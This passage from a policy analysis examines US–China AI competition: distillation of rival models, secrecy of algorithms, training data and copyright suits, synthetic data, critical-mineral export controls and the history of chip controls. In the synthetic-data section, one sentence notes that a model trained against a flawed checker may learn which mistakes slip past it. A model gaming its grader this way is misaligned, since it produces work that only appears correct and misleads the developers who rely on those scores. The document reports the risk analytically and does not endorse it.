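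Most ways of spreading know-how help both sides, but distillation mainly helps the laboratory that is behind, since the leader has no better teacher to learn from. A student model learns from answers its teacher can already give, so distillation helps a laboratory catch up but not take the lead. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not the full tenfold. Distillation also works less well as the student gets smaller. DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test, into several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

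In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

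In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Alibaba's total was more than nine times the February figure for all three companies, though better detection could explain part of the increase. Also in September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

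Anthropic responded by improving its detection, checking some kinds of customers more carefully, and sharing information with other companies and the authorities. It also changed its products to make their output less useful for training. In October, it said early results from its own measurements of its service showed that distillers could now collect 90 to 99 percent less data, while its filters wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. But The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported in December that many Chinese developers had switched to Google's models. To cut distillers off, every company with a strong enough model would have to keep them out.

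People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges can't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how much the answers improved the student models.

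ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Ho guesses that one of the company's models, Doubao Pro, is inefficient for the compute that went into it. Doing without distillation could explain that, but with only one company to go on, there could be many other reasons.

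Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because Chinese laboratories need advanced chips to distill at scale. This is only partly convincing. The laboratories do need chips to train the student model, but Anthropic also says that distillation gives them powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. If so, they can get more capability from each chip, and controls on chips alone achieve less. Restricting both chips and distillation may work better. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that limits on both could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027.

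### How long a secret could last

Leading American laboratories publish much less about their methods than they used to, so a discovery might now stay private for longer. Mertens and colleagues offer some support for this. They find that some companies consistently get more performance from their compute than others, and suggest that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But what they call "secret sauce" covers anything particular to a company, including its data and any stronger model it learned from, not only its hidden algorithms.

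Open-weight models have been matching closed ones sooner, even as the leading laboratories disclose less, which weakens the case for algorithms as the chokepoint. Distillation may be part of the reason. If the new defenses against it work and Google adopts similar ones, catch-up times in 2027 should show how much the open-weight models depended on it.

A laboratory could protect a discovery better by keeping the resulting model to itself or offering it only to selected customers. Rivals would then have few or none of the model's answers to train on, and might not know that the idea worked. But the laboratory would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

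Keeping an algorithm secret probably works best against rivals that lack the compute to run the experiments that would reveal it. Forethought argues that methods whose benefits grow with scale become hard to miss as training runs get larger. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's budgets, so if nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, someone with enough chips would probably have found it by now.

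Outsiders can see release dates, prices, benchmark scores and, for open-weight models, the design and parameter count. For closed models they usually have to guess the training compute, and they know little about the data or the failed experiments. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates for several of the most important models. Their figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show whether either company uses compute more efficiently than small developers do.

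The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues has a related problem, because it assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Ho cites a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill, who argues that progress could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated.

A single impressive release is also weak evidence of a company's know-how. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. The pretraining results that OpenAI published in November 2026 give outsiders a rare view of one company's progress over several years, but they don't reveal the methods behind it.

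## The case for training data

In the small-model experiment in the previous section, better text improved training efficiency more than better recipes did. Some people conclude that data will limit AI more than chips do. Data Stewards, a commentary site on data policy, argues that the supply of data, rather than compute or model design, may soon limit progress. In that case, a company with data that nobody else could get would have a lead that rivals could not close by buying more chips.

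### What each stage of training uses

Pretraining needs by far the most text of any training stage, and nearly any competent writing helps, so developers use web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Fine-tuning corrects this with examples that people usually write or select, such as a question paired with a good answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a task instead of an answer to imitate. It makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The task may be a mathematics problem with a known solution. For office work, developers build a simulated environment, such as a copy of an online shop with invented customers. The model clicks and types as an employee would, and the program checks whether the right customer got the right refund.

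Reinforcement learning has become much more important. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in ability were coming from spending more compute on it. In an article for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast that laboratories' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $1 billion would pay for only about nine days of the compute Anthropic was buying in the third quarter of 2026.

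### Is public text running out?

In the best-known forecast of a data shortage, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would run out of high-quality public text in 2026. Two years later, they revised this to between 2026 and 2032. Fortune (2024) attributes the change partly to new techniques that let developers train on the same text several times. Epoch AI, which published the revised forecast, estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

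How soon a developer reaches that limit depends on how it trains. Under the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, nearly 7,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a developer would exhaust the stock with a tenth of the compute.

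The forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of text leading developers have used. There may never be a clear moment when it runs out. Silicon Canals describes the forecast as one of "diminishing novelty". A developer can train a model on the same books again, but the model will learn less from them each time.

A shortage of public text would also first hurt the developer with the most chips. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much text, so the larger developer would run short while its smaller rival still had enough. The shortage would be a bottleneck that nobody controlled, and it would narrow the leader's advantage.

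### Data that a rival can't download

Data is a better candidate for a chokepoint when its owner can keep it private.

| Data | Who holds it | Could a rival produce a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone who collects it | No need, since it can collect the same text |
| Records of work with AI agents | AI companies with many users | Partly, once it has enough users of its own |
| Company records | The companies that created them | Often, from other companies in the same industry |
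| Commissioned expert tasks | AI companies and their contractors | Yes, by hiring experts |
| Robot and laboratory data | Manufacturers and research institutes | Yes, but slowly and at high cost |
| Government holdings | Governments | Partly, from another country's records |

The strongest case is for records of how people work with AI agents. Suppose an agent drafts a contract, and a lawyer rejects it twice, explains why, and accepts the third version. The record shows what a good lawyer wants, which web pages don't. A company with a better model attracts more users, collects more of these records, and can use them to improve its next model.

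An AI company may not be allowed to train on its users' records, because business customers often insist on contracts that forbid it. Chinese developers can also collect similar records from the many businesses in their own country, and distillation gives them some of the benefit of American companies' records. AI companies publish little about how much user records improve their models, so it is hard to say how large an advantage the records give.

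The private databases that ARI considers most valuable include companies' code, financial transactions and internal messages. A bank's files could teach a model how experienced staff assess a loan, but other banks have similar files. An AI company could sign an exclusive agreement with one bank, but signing one with every bank would be very hard.

Expert tasks are even easier to replace. Contractors hire doctors, programmers and other specialists to write problems and grade answers, then sell this work to competing laboratories. Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor* reports that one contractor, Surge AI, says it works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. An investor says in Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies* that the big laboratories also build training environments themselves. If the US government stopped American contractors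 from selling tasks to Chinese laboratories, those laboratories could hire some of China's many science graduates to write them.

Robot and laboratory data take longer to replace because someone has to run the machines or the experiments. Simulations can supply some robot data, but only where they match the real world closely enough. AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. The structures were in a public database, so the academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold within months didn't have to repeat the experiments. If a company had owned the structures, its rivals might have needed many years to catch up. The data would then have been a chokepoint, though only for one branch of biology.

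### American and Chinese access

ARI argues that China has several advantages in data. It has more than 700 million surveillance cameras and over a billion internet users, compared with 316 million users in the United States. Many Chinese websites block foreign visitors or require a Chinese phone number linked to an official identity, while Chinese companies can collect text from most American sites. The Chinese government has also compiled a national database of genetic and medical data, and it requires companies to get approval before sending many kinds of important data abroad.

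These advantages probably matter more for specialized systems than for general-purpose ones. Footage of people crossing a street does little to help a model fix software. ARI also cites Zhenhua Data, a company in Shenzhen that secretly compiled files on more than 2 million people around the world. The files were a serious invasion of privacy but would add little to a training set. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would equal less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the estimated stock of public text.

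The medical database is a better example, because a foreign company could not easily collect comparable records. It could give Chinese developers an advantage in medicine or biology, though other countries have large health datasets too. ARI recognizes that the United States also has advantages. Google, YouTube, X and Facebook collect data from users in nearly every country, and agreements with the European Union, Britain and several Asian and Pacific countries let American companies move data across borders. China has a pilot with Singapore and a nonbinding agreement with Southeast Asian countries.

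The first advantage on ARI's list is legal. Around mid-2025, ARI counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over AI training against American companies and around five against Chinese ones. It also says the Chinese government could make such suits disappear if they interfered with its plans. But the number of lawsuits doesn't show how much they restrict companies, which depends on how the cases end.

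### What copyright has cost so far

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had copied from pirate websites. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of the more than 482,000 books covered.

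Anthropic's payment was a penalty for piracy, not the price of training data. The judge who first heard the case had ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that downloading them from pirate sites was not. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. At $20 each, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million.

The legal question is whether training counts as fair use, which allows copying protected work without permission for some purposes. Meta won a fair-use ruling in 2025. But on September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, in the first appellate decision on AI training, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had used headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by editors at Westlaw, a legal database. The court called this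 use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

The decision may not affect frontier developers much, because the judges stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reasoning in other AI cases. The decision shows how the owner of a specialized database could stop a competitor from training on it, even when the database summarizes public documents.

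A larger case is still undecided. Authors and publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan, and both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November. Publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each eligible work, which would total $8.1 billion if all of them qualified.

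### A cost or a chokepoint?

Developers already pay for some data. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that a healthy licensing market exists. It cited agreements between The New York Times and Amazon, the Associated Press and OpenAI, and Universal Music and Nvidia.

Sag (2026), a law professor, replies in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that such deals cover a tiny fraction of the text a frontier model needs. Sag expects a market for concentrated sources such as Reddit, but thinks licensing can't work for billions of separate rights. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, paying Anthropic's $3,000 a book for the whole 300-trillion-token stock would cost about $7 trillion. Most web pages would be far cheaper than books, but somebody would still have to find and pay their owners.

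Copyright owners have little power individually. Most want to be paid, and a developer that loses one newspaper can train on others. They would have more power if they bargained together, like Marshall's plasterers. Songwriters do this through organizations such as ASCAP, which licenses millions of works, but Sag doubts that collective licensing can handle billions.

A court has more power over training data than any copyright owner. If Stein ruled against OpenAI and higher courts agreed, developers could lose the right to use much of their pretraining data unless they paid for it. The Justice Department told Stein that requiring paid licenses would put American companies at a "competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026,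 *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). That seems plausible, since a fee that Google could easily pay might keep a start-up from training a model at all.

Copyright could therefore give large American companies an advantage over small ones, and China an advantage over the United States. But like a moratorium on data centers, it is a limit a country sets for itself, and Congress could remove it.

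Chinese developers won't necessarily escape copyright law. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the American government's position with Recital 106 of the European Union's AI Act, which says that companies offering general-purpose models in Europe should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train them. Those rules let owners opt out of some uses of their work. A Chinese company could avoid these rules by staying out of the European market, though people could still download its open-weight models.

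### Turning compute into data

The main objection to the case for data is that developers can use compute to make more data. Villalobos and colleagues listed synthetic data, which AI models generate, among the ways to keep improving those models once public text runs out.

Suppose a model solves a type of hard mathematics problem 5 percent of the time. If it makes 64 independent attempts at each problem, it will find at least one correct solution to about 96 percent of them. The developer then trains the model on the correct solutions, and the model gets better at such problems and can try harder ones. If the model succeeded only 0.1 percent of the time, 64 attempts would solve only about 6 percent of the problems, so using compute this way works best on problems just beyond what the model can reliably do.

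This also requires a reliable way to tell which solutions are correct. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts one in every 1,000 wrong ones. If 5 percent of the attempts are correct, 98 percent of the accepted answers, which become the new training data, will be correct. If the checker instead accepts one in every ten wrong answers, only 34 percent will be. More compute would then produce more bad data. The model may even learn what kinds of mistakes get past the checker.

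Mathematics suits this method well because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or check a formal proof line by line. In coding, a program can run the model's code against a set of tests. These tests are less reliable than a proof checker, because code can pass them and still fail in situations they don't cover. But they take little effort to run, and developers can write more of them.

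Legal strategies and business plans are hard to test. Experts may disagree about them, and their results may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Another AI model can grade the work quickly, but it may score an answer that sounds good above one that is right. Developers therefore still need human experts and records of real outcomes, both of which cost more and take longer to get than automated grades.

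In mathematics and coding, then, a developer with plenty of chips can make up for a shortage of human data, and one short of chips will also produce less synthetic data. This strengthens the case for chips as the chokepoint. Human data should remain more valuable in fields where answers are hard to check, unless the skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to those fields. There is some reason to expect they will. Barber and Denain quote Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as observing that models trained on many kinds of checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning. But a model that reasons well about a contract may still not know which clauses a client will accept. A company whose agents already work for law firms can learn this from its users, if they allow it, while a rival has to win its own customers first.

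## The case that leverage runs both ways: rare earths, gallium, germanium and electrical equipment

Frontier AI needs all of its inputs, so a shortage of any one can hold back a country that leads in the rest. ARI concludes from this that the United States should try to lead in every input. It also warns that American dependence on Chinese rare earth metals could hold back data centers and the equipment that powers them.

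ARI is right that a lead in chips alone doesn't give a country command of AI. But it needs only enough of each input, not more than its rival has. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't hurt American developers as long as they can power their own chips. A shortage gives a rival leverage only if the rival can make it worse, as China might by withholding metals and equipment that power plants, data centers and chip factories need.

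Suppose the United States can cut China off from chips, China can cut the United States off from magnets, and neither has a substitute. Then either can stop the other's AI projects, and the country that can hold out longer has the advantage. China's leverage therefore depends on how soon a cutoff would hurt and how long the damage would last, as well as its market share.

### Rare earths in motors and chipmaking tools

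The rare earths are 17 metals best known for their use in permanent magnets. Magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron make motors smaller and more efficient. These magnets weaken as they get hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium. Data centers use such motors in their cooling fans and pumps, and lithography machines use magnets in the motors that move each wafer into position.

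A data center could cool its chips with motors that have no permanent magnets, though these would use somewhat more space and electricity. ASML would find it much harder to redesign a lithography machine to work without the magnets. But the magnets last for years, so a cutoff would stop production of new machines and leave the existing ones running.

Yttrium, another rare earth, may give China more leverage over chipmaking. Factories etch wafers with plasma, a reactive gas that also eats away at the inside of the etching machine. Particles from worn parts can ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the parts with yttrium compounds (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* ["125 times dearer than in China: Europe and Japan struggle to buy yttrium oxide"]). Factories have to keep replacing these parts. Yttrium also goes into the heat-resistant coating on gas turbine blades, so a shortage could delay the turbines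 that data centers want for on-site power.

China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) puts China's share of refining at 80 to 90 percent. China also has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate the heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, from one another, according to an estimate that 王 cites from the consultancy CRU.

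The hard part of producing rare earths is separating them. They occur mixed together in ore and are so alike chemically that a refinery has to repeat the process hundreds of times to get a pure metal. Separation also produces a lot of toxic waste. China spent decades building this industry at prices that competitors couldn't match, and the Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source, closed in 2002. Even ore from Myanmar now goes to China for processing. In 2024 the United States imported 80 percent of the rare earths it used, according to the US Geological Survey.

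### Gallium, germanium and the trouble with by-products

Electricity reaches a data center at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one, and every step down in voltage wastes some power as heat. Transistors made of gallium nitride switch faster than silicon ones and waste less power, and data centers use them widely in power electronics, according to Hart and Funaiole in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Gallium is also in some of the lasers that carry data between servers, but the AI processors are mostly silicon.

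Silicon could also do much of the power conversion. If going back to it raised each AI chip's electricity use by 3 percent, this would add about $30 a year to the roughly $10,000 cost of owning and powering a chip, based on the costs in the electricity section. Gallium is harder to replace in lasers. Indium phosphide works at some of the same wavelengths, but China has restricted exports of indium as well.

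Manufacturers add germanium to the core of optical fiber so that it bends light more strongly than the surrounding glass, which keeps the light inside the fiber. Data centers need fiber to connect their servers to each other and to the outside world, though existing cables would keep working through a germanium embargo.

China produces 99 percent of the world's primary (not recycled) gallium and about 60 percent of its germanium, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*. Many countries have gallium ore, and Hart and Funaiole attribute China's dominance to years of industrial policy that pushed competitors out of the market. Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, according to the USGS summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). China can now make 1,600 tons of gallium a year, while the world produced about 900 in 2025.

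Gallium is a byproduct of aluminum production. Refiners extract it from the liquid they use to turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum. They get germanium from zinc smelting residues and coal ash. A ton of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium, worth $22 at the average import price in 2024 if refiners recovered all of it. The same ton yields several hundred dollars' worth of aluminum, so miners don't dig up more bauxite when the gallium price rises. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that a 10 percent rise in the price increases gallium supply by only about 4 percent in the short run.

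But the ore that companies already mine contains plenty of gallium. A refinery that processes 2 million tons of bauxite a year handles about 100 tons of gallium, five times what the United States uses annually. Most refineries outside China throw the gallium away because they don't have the equipment to extract it. American-funded projects are meant to change this, but Hart and Funaiole don't expect them to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

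### Transformers and batteries

The United States depends on China for finished electrical equipment. China is the largest producer of transformers and makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Both industries grew up with an enormous home market. China needs many transformers for the power plants it builds, and Chinese carmakers buy enough batteries for factories to cut their costs through scale.

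Besides transformers, a data center needs switchgear to direct the current and isolate faults, and batteries to keep the servers running until backup generators start. A site that runs on solar panels needs far more batteries. A Chinese ban on battery exports would make off-grid solar, one of the main ways to power a data center without a grid connection, much more expensive. Developers could still burn gas or buy batteries from South Korean and Japanese companies.

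South Korea, Japan, Germany and Mexico also export transformers, but many manufacturers already have long backlogs and couldn't quickly replace Chinese production. Transformers last for decades, so without Chinese equipment, American companies could keep running their existing sites but would open new ones more slowly.

Large transformers are also much harder to smuggle than metals. One can weigh more than 100 tons, while the United States uses only 19 tons of gallium a year, which would fit on one truck. China has so far applied its controls mainly to materials. The closest it has come to restricting electrical equipment appears to be the rules on lithium battery technology that it announced in October 2025 and soon suspended.

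### How China built up its controls

In August 2023, China began requiring a license for exports of gallium and germanium. Exporters had to name the final user, which made it hard for traders outside China to rebuild their stocks, as USGS's *Gallium* (2025) notes. On December 3, 2024, China banned most sales of both metals to the United States. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment that Washington had expanded the day before.

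In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China extended its export licensing to seven rare earths. That October it claimed authority over goods made in other countries, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. Beijing could thus have required a license for a machine that a Dutch company sold to a Taiwanese one.

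Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and in November China suspended for a year both the October rules and the ban on gallium and germanium sales. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions by about two months. The table below adds the dates of the earlier controls to those from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

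| Start | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling goods with military uses to the US military | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
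| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth rules, including for foreign-made goods, and controls on battery technology | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, says in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China has extended the suspension of measures aimed at the United States without dismantling its export-control system. The White House had described the Busan agreement as the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but China never published anything so sweeping.

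Licenses alone can keep supply very low. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said after the Busan deal that it generally had permits for Asia and Europe but still had none for the United States. China exported about 60 tons of yttrium oxide to the United States in March 2026, none in May or June, and some in July. According to 王, some licensed Chinese suppliers won't ship because they fear their customers will resell to a restricted buyer.

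### What the shortages have done

Prices have risen much more outside China than inside it. In the three months after China announced the 2023 licenses, the price of gallium rose 18 percent in China and 68 percent worldwide, according to the US International Trade Commission. Gallium reached a record $1,850 per kilogram outside China in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025. By November, gallium cost about 12 times as much abroad as in China, and dysprosium about 20 times as much. Yttrium oxide cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, at roughly $1.15 million a ton compared with $9,144.

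These price gaps are better evidence of a real shortage than the prices alone. If smugglers could easily get the metals out of China, their sales would bring the two prices together. An American company reported in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers were mislabeling gallium and shipping it through third countries. But China's recorded exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94 percent in 2025, and the price gap suggests that smugglers replaced only a small part of the lost exports.

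Schnebele estimates from American customs data that imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tons in 2024 to 25 tons in 2025, even though China's export ban was in force for most of 2025. Much of it came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recover gallium from factory scrap. These imports kept American companies supplied, but most of the scrap came from Chinese metal, so recycled gallium can't replace Chinese supply indefinitely. American users had 3.4 tons in stock at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks.

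According to a 2023 report cited by United Nations University, the Pentagon had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. Washington has since launched Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. A year's supply of gallium would cost only about $35 million at the record price, as much as Anthropic was spending on compute every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. But the metal is hard to find, and large government purchases during a shortage could leave less for manufacturers.

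Japan is the best test of how mineral controls affect chipmaking. *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* ("China's rare earth controls send yttrium prices up 174-fold as Japan seeks a way out") (吳, 2026) reports that China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about a possible Taiwan emergency. China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same period of 2026. Japan bought more from other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent.

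The shortage affected makers of protective coatings. Two North American coating firms told Reuters in February that they had paused some production. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese producer of coating materials, said in August that it had too little yttrium to supply customers in China. Yet the Japanese memory-chip maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected.

Kioxia's statement shows that a chipmaker can get through at least several months of severe restrictions, but not that the industry could manage for years. Several companies operate between the yttrium trader and the chip factory, and each may have stocks to use up first. The Financial Times reported in October that Japan could run short within months. A Japanese minister denied it, but the government keeps the size of its rare metal reserves secret.

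### Could a cutoff stop AI hardware?

USGS (2025) estimated how much the American economy would lose if China cut off each of dozens of minerals for a year. Its model first calculates how far the price would rise and how much other countries could supply. It then uses data on what industries buy from one another to estimate how the lost production would spread.

| Material | Main use | Estimated US loss from a one-year cutoff |
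|---|---|---|
| Samarium | Heat-resistant magnets, often for military equipment | $4.5 billion |
| Terbium | Keeping magnets strong when hot | $1.8 billion |
| Dysprosium | Keeping magnets strong when hot | $1.6 billion |
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers, radar | $1.4 billion |
| Germanium | Optical fiber, infrared lenses | $0.8 billion |
| Neodymium | Permanent magnets | $0.4 billion |
| Yttrium | Coatings for etching machines and turbine blades | $0.3 billion |

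These losses add up to about $11 billion, or roughly 0.04 percent of the American economy. The largest, for samarium, has little to do with AI. The estimates are uncertain. An earlier USGS model put the loss from gallium alone at $3.1 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. That model assumed China stopped exporting to all countries, while the later one started from American imports.

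The real losses could be higher. The earlier model predicted that a complete cutoff would make gallium about 2.5 times as expensive, and by April 2026 the price had more than tripled. The models also cover only a single year, in which companies can draw on stocks and spare capacity. If China cut off many materials at once, companies might lose both a material and its substitute, as with gallium and indium in lasers.

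The earlier model also shows why these metals matter even though they cost little. Higher prices accounted for only 6 percent of the loss from gallium, and nearly all the rest came from products that companies couldn't make.

But other industries would probably run short before AI companies did. In the earlier model, a full cutoff reduced the supply of gallium outside China by about 40 percent. Data centers could account for a little over a tenth of world demand in 2030, according to Van de Graaf, so they would have enough if they outbid other buyers, which they could afford to do. Makers of light bulbs and toys were among the industries that lost the largest share of their output in the model.

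A long cutoff of yttrium and magnet metals would be more dangerous if China also enforced it against Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chip factories would eventually run out of good replacement parts, and more of their chips would have defects. ASML might have to delay new machines. American AI companies could not fully protect themselves by bidding more, because the shortage would affect the factories that make everyone's chips.

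China would suffer too. It buys memory chips and chipmaking equipment from the same countries, and Mitsui Kinzoku had opened its Chinese sales office only in April, to sell coating materials to the country's chip industry. Over time, though, Chinese suppliers might replace foreign ones. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei suggests that China may be limiting exports of raw materials while it keeps exporting finished goods, so that foreign companies come to depend on the finished goods instead. Some Japanese carmakers are reportedly considering buying more Chinese motors and magnets.

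### What China has gained in negotiations

In Busan, the United States agreed to cap the tariffs from Trump's second term at about 20 percent. It also suspended a new export control rule for a year. The rule would have extended controls to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists, making it harder for companies such as Huawei to buy American technology through subsidiaries.

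The timing suggests that minerals were a major reason for these concessions, since China had announced its widest controls only three weeks earlier. American companies were also pressing for help. Reuters reported that one large company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it couldn't get rare earth licenses, and the White House raised the matter with China. American officials say the agreement was meant to lift the restrictions China had imposed in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

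But China also promised to buy 25 million tons of soybeans a year, and both governments wanted relief from each other's tariffs. The evidence therefore can't show how much the United States would have conceded without the mineral controls. The controls are even harder to link to the later American decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, because Nvidia had its own reasons to want those sales.

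The main American chip controls remain in place. The United States introduced new curbs on AI chips in the fall of 2026 despite the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). So far, China's leverage has made chip controls more damaging to the United States, and may have delayed or softened some of them, but it has not forced Washington to give them up.

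China has continued to put pressure on the United States. When American negotiators asked for more rare earths in a call on November 6, the Chinese side complained about recent American restrictions. The trade truce and the suspension of the October 2025 rules both expire on January 10, 2027. Hart and Funaiole suggest that China may be holding back gallium licenses partly to gain bargaining power while giving up little, though they say the reason could also be a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, or a wish to help Chinese manufacturers.

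## Have chip controls held?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, which is the most direct test of whether chips are the chokepoint. If they are, a country cut off from the best chips should fall behind and stay behind. If algorithms or researchers matter more, it should soon catch up by getting more out of the chips it has. The result is hard to interpret because Washington kept changing the controls and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

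### Four years of changing rules

The first controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, which computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data at less than half the speed. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, dropped the data-exchange limit, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's computing power.

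| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the A100, the H100 and equipment for advanced chip factories |
| November 2023 | Bars the H800; Chinese-owned companies need a license wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets chip quotas for many countries; Commerce drops it in May |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20; Washington reverses this in July |
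| January 2026 | Opens the way to sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips in other countries |

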